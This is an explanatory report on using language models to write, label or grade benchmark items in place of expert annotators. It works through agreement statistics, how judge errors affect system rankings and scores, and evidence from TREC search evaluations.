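# Benchmarks Labelled or Written by Language Models as Substitutes for Expert Annotation

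## What is a proxy benchmark, and what does it stand in for?

A benchmark is a standard test that developers use to compare AI systems by giving them the same questions and scoring the answers in the same way. For much of what people now want from AI, such as summaries of patient records or lists of search results, only someone who knows the subject can say whether an output is good. Such people are few and their time is expensive, so many developers give part of the work to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can write questions, sort documents and assess answers. A proxy benchmark is a test whose questions, labels or grades come from a language model. It stands in for an expert benchmark, which is a test with labels from human experts.

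Any benchmark has four parts: the items (questions or documents), the reference labels (the answers or verdicts that count as correct), a scoring rule, and the systems under test. A system may be a single model, a search engine, or a pipeline containing several models. GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, is a simple example. Each item is a word problem, its reference label is the right answer, and a system scores a point when its answer matches the label exactly.

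*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, treats a set of mathematical word problems as a stand-in for the ability to reason through several steps of mathematics. Every benchmark is a proxy in that sense. This report uses "proxy benchmark" more narrowly, to mean a benchmark that stands in for another benchmark. If the expert benchmark measures the wrong thing, even a proxy that imitates it perfectly will too.

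### Expert labels and why they are scarce

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) observes that researchers often treat human labels as "ground truth". The term overstates their reliability a little, because an expert label records what a qualified person decided about an item, and qualified people make mistakes and disagree with one another. Evaluators use these labels as the standard because they usually have nothing better to check them against.

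Annotators' qualifications still matter. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) cites work on material from marginalised communities in which annotators who knew about gang-related activity disagreed strongly with annotators who did not. Labels are easier to get from annotators without that knowledge, but they differ from the labels that knowledgeable annotators would give.

RAND, the American research institute, identifies the high cost and slow speed of expert grading as a constraint on testing language models at scale. Other constraints depend on the field. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of teams that run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), describes regulated industries with no public data, where teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. An insurance team in the same study learned of its agent's errors only through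 financial losses or delays in approving patients' care.

An expert's answer to a fixed question can also be reused to test every later system, whereas a grade on a free-form answer applies only to that answer. When the developer changes the system, its answers change, and the expert has to grade the new ones. A team that produces a new version every week would need experts to grade its answers each time.

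### Three jobs a model can take over

A language model can write the items, label real items, or grade what the systems produce.

Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, used language models to write test items. In one of the tests they imitated, a system must identify which of 17 purposes lies behind each transcribed enquiry about flights. The researchers gave a model a description of the task, one real example for each purpose and some guidance on style, and the model wrote new enquiries. These synthetic items replace human judgement about what travellers ask and how they phrase it. They also replace the annotator, because the model supplies the purpose along with the enquiry. Maheshwari and colleagues had in mind fields such as healthcare and banking, where privacy rules can make real annotated data unavailable.

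When a language model labels existing material, its label replaces a trained reader's decision about which category an item belongs to, such as whether a document is relevant to a search query. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to study how researchers evaluate machine-generated text in 14,171 conference papers. Three language models answered four yes-or-no questions about each paper, including whether it used a model as a grader. A majority vote settled the answers, and a fourth model checked them for the papers that dealt with text generation. Eleven researchers then annotated 110 of the papers. On the question about graders, the final machine labels matched the human verdict for 95% of papers, while two human readers matched each other for 89%. On the vaguer question of whether a paper concerned text generation, the machine labels did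 slightly worse than a second human reader, at 77% against 82%.

A language model acts as a judge when it grades answers that other systems have already given. It replaces a reader's verdict on the quality of a particular piece of text that has no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two chatbots answer a question about the US Federal Reserve's purchases of bonds, then a follow-up request for three examples of the effect on daily life. One chatbot repeated itself, while the other gave examples about interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, received both conversations and picked the second chatbot, with a short explanation.

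A judge can compare two answers, as GPT-4 did here, or score each answer alone. The number of comparisons grows quickly as systems are added, since 20 systems make 190 pairs. Scoring takes fewer judgments, but the two methods can disagree. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when it compares them directly.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use "LLM-as-a-judge" for any labelling that people used to do. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of how researchers use judges outside English, distinguishes labelling from grading because a grader's reliability directly affects the conclusions about the system it grades. The distinction is worth keeping because a wrong label in an answer key is the same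 for every system tested, whereas a judge assesses each system's output separately and can err in favour of one of them.

Many automatic tests need no judge, because a program can compile code and run it against a suite of tests, or compare a number with the answer key. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% used exact matching for at least part of the score. Somebody still has to write the questions and the key, and if a language model wrote them, the test is a proxy even when the scoring is mechanical. Most practical work can't be checked this way. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes coding as a rare case in which developers get a fast automatic signal of correctness.

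### A brief history

For years, researchers scored translations and summaries by how much their wording overlapped with a human reference text. These scores are a poor measure of whether a text is coherent, and a worse measure of whether an open-ended answer is good. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write tests of how other models behave. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers about as often as people agreed with each other. They called this use of a model "LLM-as-a-judge", and the name is still used.

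Much of the later work relied on a 2023 study in which Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six chatbots to 80 questions and had 58 people compare them in pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. On the opening questions, when GPT-4 and the human both had a clear preference, they agreed in 85% of cases, while two humans agreed in 81%. These figures exclude about a third of the votes, which were ties or cases where GPT-4 changed its pick when the order changed. Counting those votes as ties lowers the figures to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice.

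GPT-4 did about as well as another person at judging which reply people would prefer. The people in the study were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues count as experts because they were more skilled than the average crowd worker. Agreement with them on preferences is weak evidence that GPT-4 would agree with a cardiologist checking a dosage. In the same study, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with ten mathematics questions, and the researchers found that a wrong answer in front of it could mislead it even on a problem it could solve. When they had GPT-4 work out its own solution first and then gave it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3. Today's models are far better at mathematics, so the failure rate itself is only of historical interest, but judging what people like is still different from judging what is correct.

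### Choosing a version and reporting a score

People use benchmarks to rank systems and to measure how well a single system performs, and a proxy may serve one purpose but fail the other. A team choosing among three versions of a medical chatbot only needs the benchmark to put them in the right order. Later, the team may want to tell a hospital what share of questions the chatbot answers correctly, which requires the score itself to be accurate.

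Suppose experts would accept 62%, 68% and 71% of the answers from the three versions, and a lenient judge accepts 75%, 80% and 82%. The team correctly keeps the third version. But if it reports 82% to the hospital, it overstates the chatbot's accuracy by 11 points, more than the 9-point gap between the experts' ratings of the best and worst versions.

The flight enquiries show the same thing with real data. Maheshwari and colleagues ranked six language models on the human-made test and on imitations of it. The imitation written by GPT-4o gave the same ranking as the real test, except that two adjacent models swapped places, but its scores were typically off by about 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would have served a developer well for picking the best of the six, but would have badly misled them about how good that model was. On a harder task, finding and classifying names in text, the ranking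 was preserved less well.

A proxy preserves the ranking of systems when its errors affect them all about equally, but they don't always. Zheng and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. Two of the three judges, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model, each rated the padded answer higher in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in 2. The first two judges could therefore misrank two versions of a chatbot if one was wordier. Rankings are also harder to get right when systems are close in quality, as successive versions of one product tend to be. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on chatbots of similar quality and nearly 100% of the time on chatbots far apart in quality.

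Another weakness of absolute scores is that they depend on the judge. In the same study, GPT-4 gave the chatbot GPT-3.5 an average of 7.94 out of 10. Readers can't interpret that score without knowing which model gave it, and Zheng and colleagues expected a change of judge to shift such scores more than pairwise preferences. A developer who upgrades the judge halfway through a project may see scores jump for reasons unrelated to the product.

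### How common the practice is

Research papers on text generation now use language-model judges more often than human evaluation. Yang and colleagues counted 3,334 papers on the subject from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1% used a model as a judge. In 2025, 46% did, while the share with human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. These counts rely on labels produced by models, and nearly all the labelling errors were false positives, so 46% may be a little high. Medicine started using model judges later, but their use there is growing quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 7 studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

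Synthetic items are also common. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024, and 31% of them took at least some items from a language model. Only 17% used a judge, and 13% used human ratings.

Companies have been slower to stop relying on human reviewers. *Measuring Agents in Production* has data on how 31 deployed agents were evaluated: 74% relied on human checking and 52% on a language-model judge, and many used both. Every interviewed team that used a judge also had human reviewers, who typically checked the cases where the judge had low confidence and a random sample of the rest. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of people who build products on language models, likewise found that they hope for automated evaluation but still depend heavily on human judgement.

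Governments have begun to issue advice on automatic grading. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of public bodies that test AI, describes such grading, "often by an LLM", as increasingly central to how organisations compare models. It tells evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. In the count by Yang and colleagues, only 16% of the papers from 2025 compared their judge with human evaluation, or roughly one in three of those that used a judge.

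## How is agreement with experts measured, and why can wrong labels still give the right ranking?

Evaluators check a judge by giving it answers that experts have already marked. They can measure item-level agreement, which is how often the judge and the expert reach the same verdict on an answer, or ranking agreement, which is how closely the two match in how they rank whole systems. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other, so the claim that a judge agrees with experts is ambiguous unless the kind of agreement is specified.

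The invented figures below are enough to calculate all the usual measures. Five systems answered the same 100 questions, and an expert and a judge both marked every answer right or wrong.

| System | Right answers, according to the expert | Right answers that the judge accepted | Wrong answers that the judge accepted | All answers that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 15 | 60 |
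| 2 | 60 | 54 | 21 | 75 |
| 3 | 70 | 62 | 10 | 72 |
| 4 | 80 | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| 5 | 90 | 82 | 6 | 88 |
| Total | 350 | 315 | 60 | 375 |

### Agreement on single answers

Accuracy is the share of answers on which the judge and the expert agree. The judge accepted 315 of the 350 right answers and rejected 90 of the 150 wrong ones, so it matched the expert on 405 answers out of 500, or 81%. That is only 11 points higher than a judge would score by accepting every answer, since 70% of the answers were right.

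Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for agreement by luck. The expert marked 70% of the answers right and the judge accepted 75%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, both would say "right" for 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of answers and both would say "wrong" for 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%, which makes 60% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

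kappa = (0.81 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.525

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that accepts everything would get 0. For scores on a scale, weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. Researchers often describe a kappa above about 0.6 as "substantial" and one above about 0.8 as "almost perfect".

Accuracy and kappa both combine two kinds of mistake, which sensitivity and specificity measure separately. Sensitivity, q1, is the share of right answers the judge accepts, here 315/350 = 0.90. Specificity, q0, is the share of wrong answers it rejects, here 90/150 = 0.60. This judge is lenient, since it rejects only 10% of right answers but accepts 40% of wrong ones.

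Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately also helps because kappas are hard to compare between test sets with different shares of right answers. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, marks a batch in which 95% of the answers are right, its accuracy rises to 88.5% but its kappa falls to 0.29.

When judges give marks on a scale, evaluators often report a correlation, which is high whenever the judge's marks rise and fall with the expert's. A judge that gives every answer one point more than the expert has a perfect correlation but never agrees with the expert. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges for both correlation and agreement. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human marks, but only 27 also passed the agreement test, which compared them with the average kappa of 0.80 between pairs of human annotators.

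An agreement figure also depends on which humans gave the ratings, so it can't be interpreted unless the report says who they were. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. One judge's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the three experts' ratings, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with the five crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were consistent enough to count as reliable, but they apparently measured something different, since the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did.

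### Agreement on the order of systems

To compare rankings, evaluators give each system two scores, here the number of answers the expert marked right and the number the judge accepted. Pearson's correlation measures how close the five pairs of scores lie to a straight line, and is 0.93. Spearman's correlation does the same with ranks instead of scores. It is 0.90 because the judge's ranking differs from the expert's only in putting system 2 above system 3.

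Kendall's tau counts pairs of systems. Five systems make ten pairs. The judge and the expert order nine of them the same way and one differently, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. In general, if there are N pairs, no ties, and D pairs on which the two rankings differ, then

tau = ((N − D) − D) / N = 1 − 2D/N

and so D/N, the share of pairs ordered differently, is (1 − tau)/2. A tau of 0.8 means that 10% of pairs are the wrong way round, and a tau of 0 means that half are, as with a random order. Where systems tie, researchers use a variant called tau-b, and the conversion is only approximate.

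This conversion makes tau the easiest of the three to interpret. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges rank nine chatbots, which make 36 pairs, and compared each ranking with one based on human votes. The best two judges each had a tau of 0.889, which means they put 2 pairs in the wrong order. Another two had 0.667 (6 pairs), and the worst had 0.167 (15 pairs). Random guessing would get about 18 pairs wrong.

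All three measures would stay the same if the judge had accepted ten more answers from every system, because they don't depend on the overall level of the scores. Anyone who wants to report a score needs the absolute error, which is the distance between the judge's score and the expert's. For the five systems the judge was off by 10, 15, 2, 0 and 2 points, an average of 5.8. You can't tell from the tau of 0.8 or the Pearson correlation of 0.93 that the judge overrated system 2 by 15 points.

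### How wrong verdicts become scores

The link between a judge's mistakes and the score it reports is simple arithmetic. Suppose a system gets a share t of its answers right. The judge accepts a share q1 of those, which contributes q1 × t to the score. It also accepts a share 1 − q0 of the wrong answers, which contributes (1 − q0) × (1 − t). The reported score p is the sum:

p = q1·t + (1 − q0)(1 − t)

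Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, trace this relationship to a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. (With estimates of q1 and q0, evaluators can also solve it for t and so correct the score.)

For example, a judge might have q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.70, and two systems, A and B, might be right 60% and 70% of the time.

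- A scores 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.69.
- B scores 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.755.

Both scores are too high, and the gap of 10 points has shrunk to 6.5, but B is still ahead. Collecting the terms in t shows why:

p = (q1 + q0 − 1)·t + (1 − q0)

This is a straight line with slope q1 + q0 − 1, here 0.65. The slope, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If it is above zero and the same for all systems, a better system gets a higher score, even if the scores are wrong. With these error rates, the reported score is correct only for a system that is right 86% of the time. It is too high for systems below that level and too low for systems above it.

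The smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. With this judge, it takes roughly twice as many questions to separate A from B as it would with expert labels, if the two systems' scores vary independently. Many developers would accept that because machine labels are cheap.

Now suppose the judge misses more of A's mistakes, perhaps because A writes its wrong answers more fluently, so the judge's specificity on A's answers is only 0.45. A's score becomes 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.79. B's score is still 0.755, so A ranks first even though it is the worse system. The order flips when the judge's specificity on A drops below about 0.54. Adding more questions doesn't correct the order and only makes it look more certain.

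Errors damage a ranking when they affect some systems more than others, and otherwise they distort only the scores. The padded lists of Zheng and colleagues suggested this, and the formula supports it.

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that an imperfect judge's scores recover the true ranking, given enough questions, if the judge marks answers right or wrong, does better than chance and has the same error rates on every system. They also proved that this guarantee fails with three or more score levels, even when the judge treats all systems alike.

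For example, experts might score answers 1, 2 or 3, while a judge gives 3 to every answer the experts would score 2 or 3. System C earns 3 from the experts on half its answers and 1 on the rest, an average of 2.0. System D earns 2 on 80% of its answers and 1 on the rest, an average of 1.8. The judge gives C an average of 2.0 and D an average of 2.6. The judge applies the same rule to both systems but reverses their ranking, because it overrates 2-point answers and only D has them.

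That is a reason to prefer yes-or-no verdicts where the task allows them, but it doesn't prove that five-point scales do badly in practice. When Vossler and colleagues varied their assumptions about how good the judges were, the rankings held up on some benchmarks, such as a set of science questions, but not on a set of hard mathematics problems.

A judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions with a known answer key. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right choice. In biology, Gemma was right on 76.6% of questions and Qwen on 71.8%, but the judge scored them at 69.9% and 82.6%. Gemma's lead of 5 points became a deficit of 13, and the 95% interval for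 the judged gap (Gemma minus Qwen) lay well below zero. The reversal came mainly from a difference in sensitivity, as the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's.

In law, the same judge gave the two models 72.3% and 69.8%, more than double their true scores of 33.4% and 30.8%, but the order was right and the gap was almost exactly right. Fiedler attributes this to luck, because two large errors happened to cancel. The judge could barely tell good legal reasoning from bad, with a J of 0.14 for one model and 0.18 for the other, so if its error rates had been the same for both models, the gap would have shrunk to almost nothing. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, was much better at spotting bad legal reasoning but still put the two models in the wrong order, though by a margin that chance could explain.

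### Why a high kappa does not settle the ranking

Only differences in a judge's error rates between systems can change their order, so a judge can have a poor kappa and still rank them correctly. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60 on both systems has a kappa of about 0.19 on A and B together, which most researchers would reject. It still ranks them correctly, scoring A at 0.52 and B at 0.54. However, it needs about 5,000 questions per system before this 2-point gap is twice its standard error, whereas expert labels would separate A and B equally clearly with 180.

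A judge can also have a very high kappa and still rank systems wrongly. Suppose two systems answer 70% and 72% of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge makes no mistakes on the better system but marks a tenth of the worse system's wrong answers as correct. It agrees with the expert on 98.5% of all answers, with a kappa of 0.96, yet ranks the worse system first, at 73% to 72%. A few errors can reverse the ranking when the systems are close and the errors all favour the worse one.

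Han and Kim compared judges' verdicts with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The two judges with a tau of 0.889 had kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30. The kappas were low partly because the judges could declare a tie but the sample contained no tied votes, so every tie counted as a disagreement. Visitors also differ in their tastes, and each verdict was compared with a single visitor's vote. Such disagreements largely cancel out over a hundred or so votes on the same two chatbots. For most pairs of chatbots, these two judges needed only 25 verdicts to identify reliably the chatbot that voters favoured overall, whereas about a third of the pairs required 50 or more of the visitors' own votes.

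In that study, kappa and tau put the five judges in much the same order, and the judge with the lowest tau also had the lowest kappa, 0.05. Kappa may well help to choose between judges on the same data, but it has no threshold above which the ranking is reliable.

The link is weaker in a larger comparison. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 judges on how well they ranked 63 systems, counting each way of asking a model for a score as a separate judge. The best tau was 0.83, which means that about 166 of the 1,953 pairs of systems were in the wrong order. Judges that did better on a standard test of single verdicts were not always better at ranking, and some small models trained only to score answers ranked systems about as well as general models many times their size. The comparison between the two tests is imperfect because the judges were prompted slightly differently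 in each, and the makers of some scoring models may have tuned them to the test of single verdicts.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the opposite case, in which good agreement accompanied a false finding. Six models graded 860 essays by English learners on four topics. On a random sample, their average grades had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with those of trained raters. Standard tests on the models' grades found clear differences in quality between topics, with a probability of about 1 in 5,000 of seeing such differences by chance. The trained raters' grades for all the essays showed no significant difference. The models had overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06. If the topics were systems being compared, the models would have ranked systems that the trained raters'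 grades did not significantly separate.

In Arawjo's simulations, yes-or-no labels with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time, compared with the 5% a sound test would allow. For marks on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that random noise hides a small bias, so a consistent but slightly biased judge produces false differences that look significant.

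### How a correlation can flatter a proxy

If kappa is a poor guide to rankings, evaluators can measure the ranking directly with tau. But tau can be high even when a judge can't rank the best systems, if the other systems are easy to order. For example, five of ten systems might be weak and far apart in quality, and the other five strong and nearly equal. A judge that orders the weak systems correctly, places them all below the strong ones and orders the strong ones at random will get about 40 of the 45 pairs right. Its tau will be about 0.78, even though its choice of the best system among the strong five is random.

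*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes this objection to studies of search engines, where adding more systems of varying quality can raise the correlation even if the judge cannot separate the best ones. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, found that tau fell from 0.89 over 75 search systems to 0.51 among the top 20. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, tested judges of language models and found that every one had a very low correlation with human judgements when the models were close in ability. Developers mostly compare models that are close in ability, so a correlation calculated over a wide range of models describes a comparison they seldom make.

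Averaging across subjects can also hide failures. Over the four subjects that Fiedler tested, Mistral Large's estimate of the gap between Gemma and Qwen was off by only 3.6 points on average, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The estimate was off by 17.5 points against Gemma in biology and by 8.1 points in its favour in engineering. A hospital choosing a medical chatbot would need to know the judge's error in medicine specifically.

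Every ranking involves a milder form of averaging, because a system's score is an average over questions. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, studied automatic scores for summaries, including one that counts words shared with a human-written summary. That score's correlation with human ratings was around 0.6 when they compared systems' average scores, and around 0.3 when they compared the systems' summaries of one document at a time. Both figures are valid, but the lower one applies when someone uses the score to pick the best summary of a particular document.

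With very few systems, a high tau may be luck. Four systems can be ranked in 24 orders, so a judge that ranks them at random has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the experts' ranking exactly. It has a 1 in 6 chance of getting at least five of the six pairs right, which gives a tau of 0.67 or more. A developer who tries ten such judges on the same four systems has about a 1 in 3 chance of finding at least one with a perfect tau.

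With only nine systems, tau alone could not distinguish a judge that makes random mistakes from one that favours certain companies' chatbots. Han and Kim simulated judges that disagreed with the voters as often as the real judges did, but at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range.

A correlation reported without an interval doesn't show how uncertain it is. Deutsch and colleagues calculated a 95% interval for the tau of a widely used word-overlap score on one set of news summaries, with 16 systems and 100 documents. It ran from −0.09 to 0.84, and they estimated that the score might put anywhere from 9% to 54% of pairs of systems in the wrong order. On an older collection with 58 systems, the interval was narrower but still wide, from 0.49 to 0.74.

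### Putting an interval around tau

The usual method is the bootstrap, which simulates collecting the data again by repeatedly sampling from the existing data. It works for rankings too.

1. Make two tables with a row for each system and a column for each question, one holding the expert's marks and the other the judge's.
2. Draw systems at random until there are as many as before, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some come up twice and others not at all. Do the same with the questions.
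3. Fill in both tables for the systems and questions drawn, average each row, and compute tau between the two sets of averages. Use tau-b, since a system drawn twice ties with itself.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, sort the results, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

If an evaluator draws only the questions and keeps the systems fixed, the interval describes how tau might change for the same systems on new questions. If the evaluator draws only the systems, it describes how tau might change for new systems on the same questions. Most people want to use a judge on new systems and new questions, so they need to draw both.

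Confidence intervals differ greatly in accuracy depending on whether they come from resampling systems, documents, or both. Deutsch and colleagues split their systems and documents in half at random, computed an interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. A 95% interval should do so about 95% of the time. Over three sets of human ratings, intervals from resampling both did so 82% to 98% of the time, compared with 76% to 81% for systems only and 58% to 70% for documents only. More of the uncertainty came from the choice of systems than of documents, so paying for more expert labels on the same five systems will remove only part of it.

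Even when only some questions have expert labels, the judge can mark all of them, which makes its averages steadier with little extra effort. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that confidence intervals narrowed when the automatic scores came from the whole test set rather than only the part that humans had rated.

Arawjo found that most bootstrap intervals for average scores and for differences between them were too narrow on tests with fewer than 100 questions. Arawjo didn't test intervals for tau, but there is little reason to expect them to be more accurate with so little data.

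### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the decision that someone wants to make with the proxy.

| Practical question | Measure to report |
|---|---|
| Can a machine label replace the expert's on a single answer? | Sensitivity and specificity on answers of that kind |
| Does the judge agree with an expert as well as another expert would? | Cohen's kappa, next to the kappa between two experts |
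| Which of several systems is best? | Kendall's tau among systems of similar quality, with an interval |
| Is the new version better than the old one? | Sensitivity and specificity for each version separately |
| What share of a system's answers is right? | Absolute error of the score |

Some benchmarks report several of these measures. *DV-World* (2026), which tests AI agents on making charts and other data visualisations, compares its judge with human graders on each line of the marking scheme, the total score for each task and the final leaderboard. It compares the totals using a correlation that also falls when the judge is too generous or too strict, and the leaderboards using tau-b.

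Probably the most common use of a proxy is to compare a new version of a system with an old one. Tau is no help here, because two systems make only one pair, so tau can only be 1 or −1. Fiedler recommends having experts label some answers from each version, estimating the judge's J for both, and distrusting the comparison if the two values differ clearly. A comparison can pass this check and still be wrong. In mathematics, Gemma and Qwen were practically level, at 73.8% and 73.5%, and about 430 labelled questions for each showed no clear difference in J. But the judge put Qwen ahead by 4.6 points, with an interval that excluded zero. When two versions are that close, even several hundred expert labels may not reveal a bias large enough to change which one ranks first.

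## How well do machine labels reproduce human relevance judgements in search evaluation?

Search evaluation has the longest record of scoring the same systems with both human and machine labels. Most of that record comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992.

### How TREC scores a search engine

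In a TREC search track, the organisers publish a collection of documents and a list of queries, and teams send back the ranked results from their search engines. One such set of results is called a run. A team can submit several runs from different versions of its search engine, and each run counts as a separate system when systems are ranked.

Nobody could read a whole collection for every query, so NIST merges the top results of the runs into one pool per query. Trained assessors grade each document in the pool for relevance, and documents outside it normally count as irrelevant.

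The usual score is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). In its simplest form, each result's relevance grade is divided by log₂(rank + 1), so a document in first place contributes its full grade, one in third place contributes half, and one in tenth place contributes 29%. Adding these values and dividing by the highest total any ordering could reach gives a score between 0 and 1. A number after the name, as in nDCG@10, is the number of top results counted.

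### How UMBRELA grades a passage

The best-known judge in these comparisons is UMBRELA, an open-source tool that Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues introduced in *UMBRELA* (2024). It reproduces a method developed for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. UMBRELA gives a language model one query and one passage and asks for a grade:

- 0 if the passage has nothing to do with the query
- 1 if it seems related but doesn't answer the query
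- 2 if it contains some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material
- 3 if it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer

The instructions tell the model to consider what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches it, and how trustworthy the passage is. The model then replies with only a single number. For the TREC query "do goldfish grow", a passage about feeding goldfish should get a 1, and a passage that explains only how they grow should get a 3.

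UMBRELA works with any language model. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) compared five models on several years of TREC data. The results below are for 35 systems and 25 queries from 2023.

| Model behind UMBRELA | Kappa with assessors (four grades) | Kendall's tau with the assessors' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 0.95 |
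| Llama 3 8B | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.06 | 0.87 |

FLAN-T5-large, a tiny model by current standards, barely beat chance at grading passages but still ranked the systems almost as well as GPT-4o, with a tau of 0.87. Most of its mistakes must have affected all systems about equally. It did worse on the 2020 data, with a tau of 0.72 against GPT-4o's 0.94. Still, if a model this poor at grading can reach 0.87, a high tau over a broad range of search engines is not a demanding test.

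### Three comparisons with TREC assessors

In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (early 2023), Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to regrade the results of runs from a 2021 TREC track. The system ranking based on machine labels had a Kendall's tau of 0.86 with the official ranking, so about 7% of pairs of systems changed order. The researchers still argued strongly against giving up human assessment, mainly because search engines serve people, so people should decide what is relevant. They also worried about unknown biases and about language models grading the output of other language models.

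Another doubt about such results is that a model may have seen old test data during training. The 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them, avoided this problem by using new queries. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) used the track to compare four ways of labelling the results of 77 runs. In these, assessors graded passages alone, UMBRELA graded them alone, assessors graded passages that UMBRELA had filtered, or assessors revised UMBRELA's grades.

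Over 27 queries with full human grading, UMBRELA's ranking of systems had a tau of 0.89 with the assessors' ranking. On individual queries, the average tau was only 0.55, so roughly 22% of system pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 5.5% over all 27 queries. A few wrong grades can change a system's position on a single query, but many of these errors cancel out over 27.

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness". They also found that having human assessors work with UMBRELA did not bring the ranking any closer to the fully human one. The human effort may have been unnecessary, but people who revise a machine's grades may also simply accept them. An expert who reviewed machine labels for a collection of Brazilian court decisions agreed with all of them, and the collection's makers suspected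 confirmation bias.

The 2025 track had longer queries, called narratives. One is about the effect of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business, and about how equipment and training shape athletes. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) covers 46 search runs from 12 groups. Human assessors graded results for 22 of the 105 narratives. The machine judge was an ensemble that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models.

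The overview lists the scores of all 46 runs under both sets of labels. On nDCG@30, the two rankings have a Kendall's tau of about 0.92, with 41 of the 1,035 pairs of runs ordered differently. Each run's two scores were also close, typically differing by about 0.025. As in 2024, the two sets of labels agreed less well on single narratives than on averages over all of them.

An automated process, however, had written the narratives by expanding clusters of related short queries into longer requests. GPT-4.1 and a smaller version then broke each narrative into subtopics, which people checked and edited. The assessors graded a passage from 0 to 4 mainly by how many subtopics it covered, and the judges used the same list, which probably made it easier for the two groups to agree. The result is good evidence that models can apply such a checklist, but weaker evidence that they can tell what a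 real searcher would find useful.

Even with the checklist, models often graded differently from the assessors. In 2025, a separate task invited teams to submit automatic relevance labels, and the best of 36 entries agreed with the assessors only 30% to 34% of the time.

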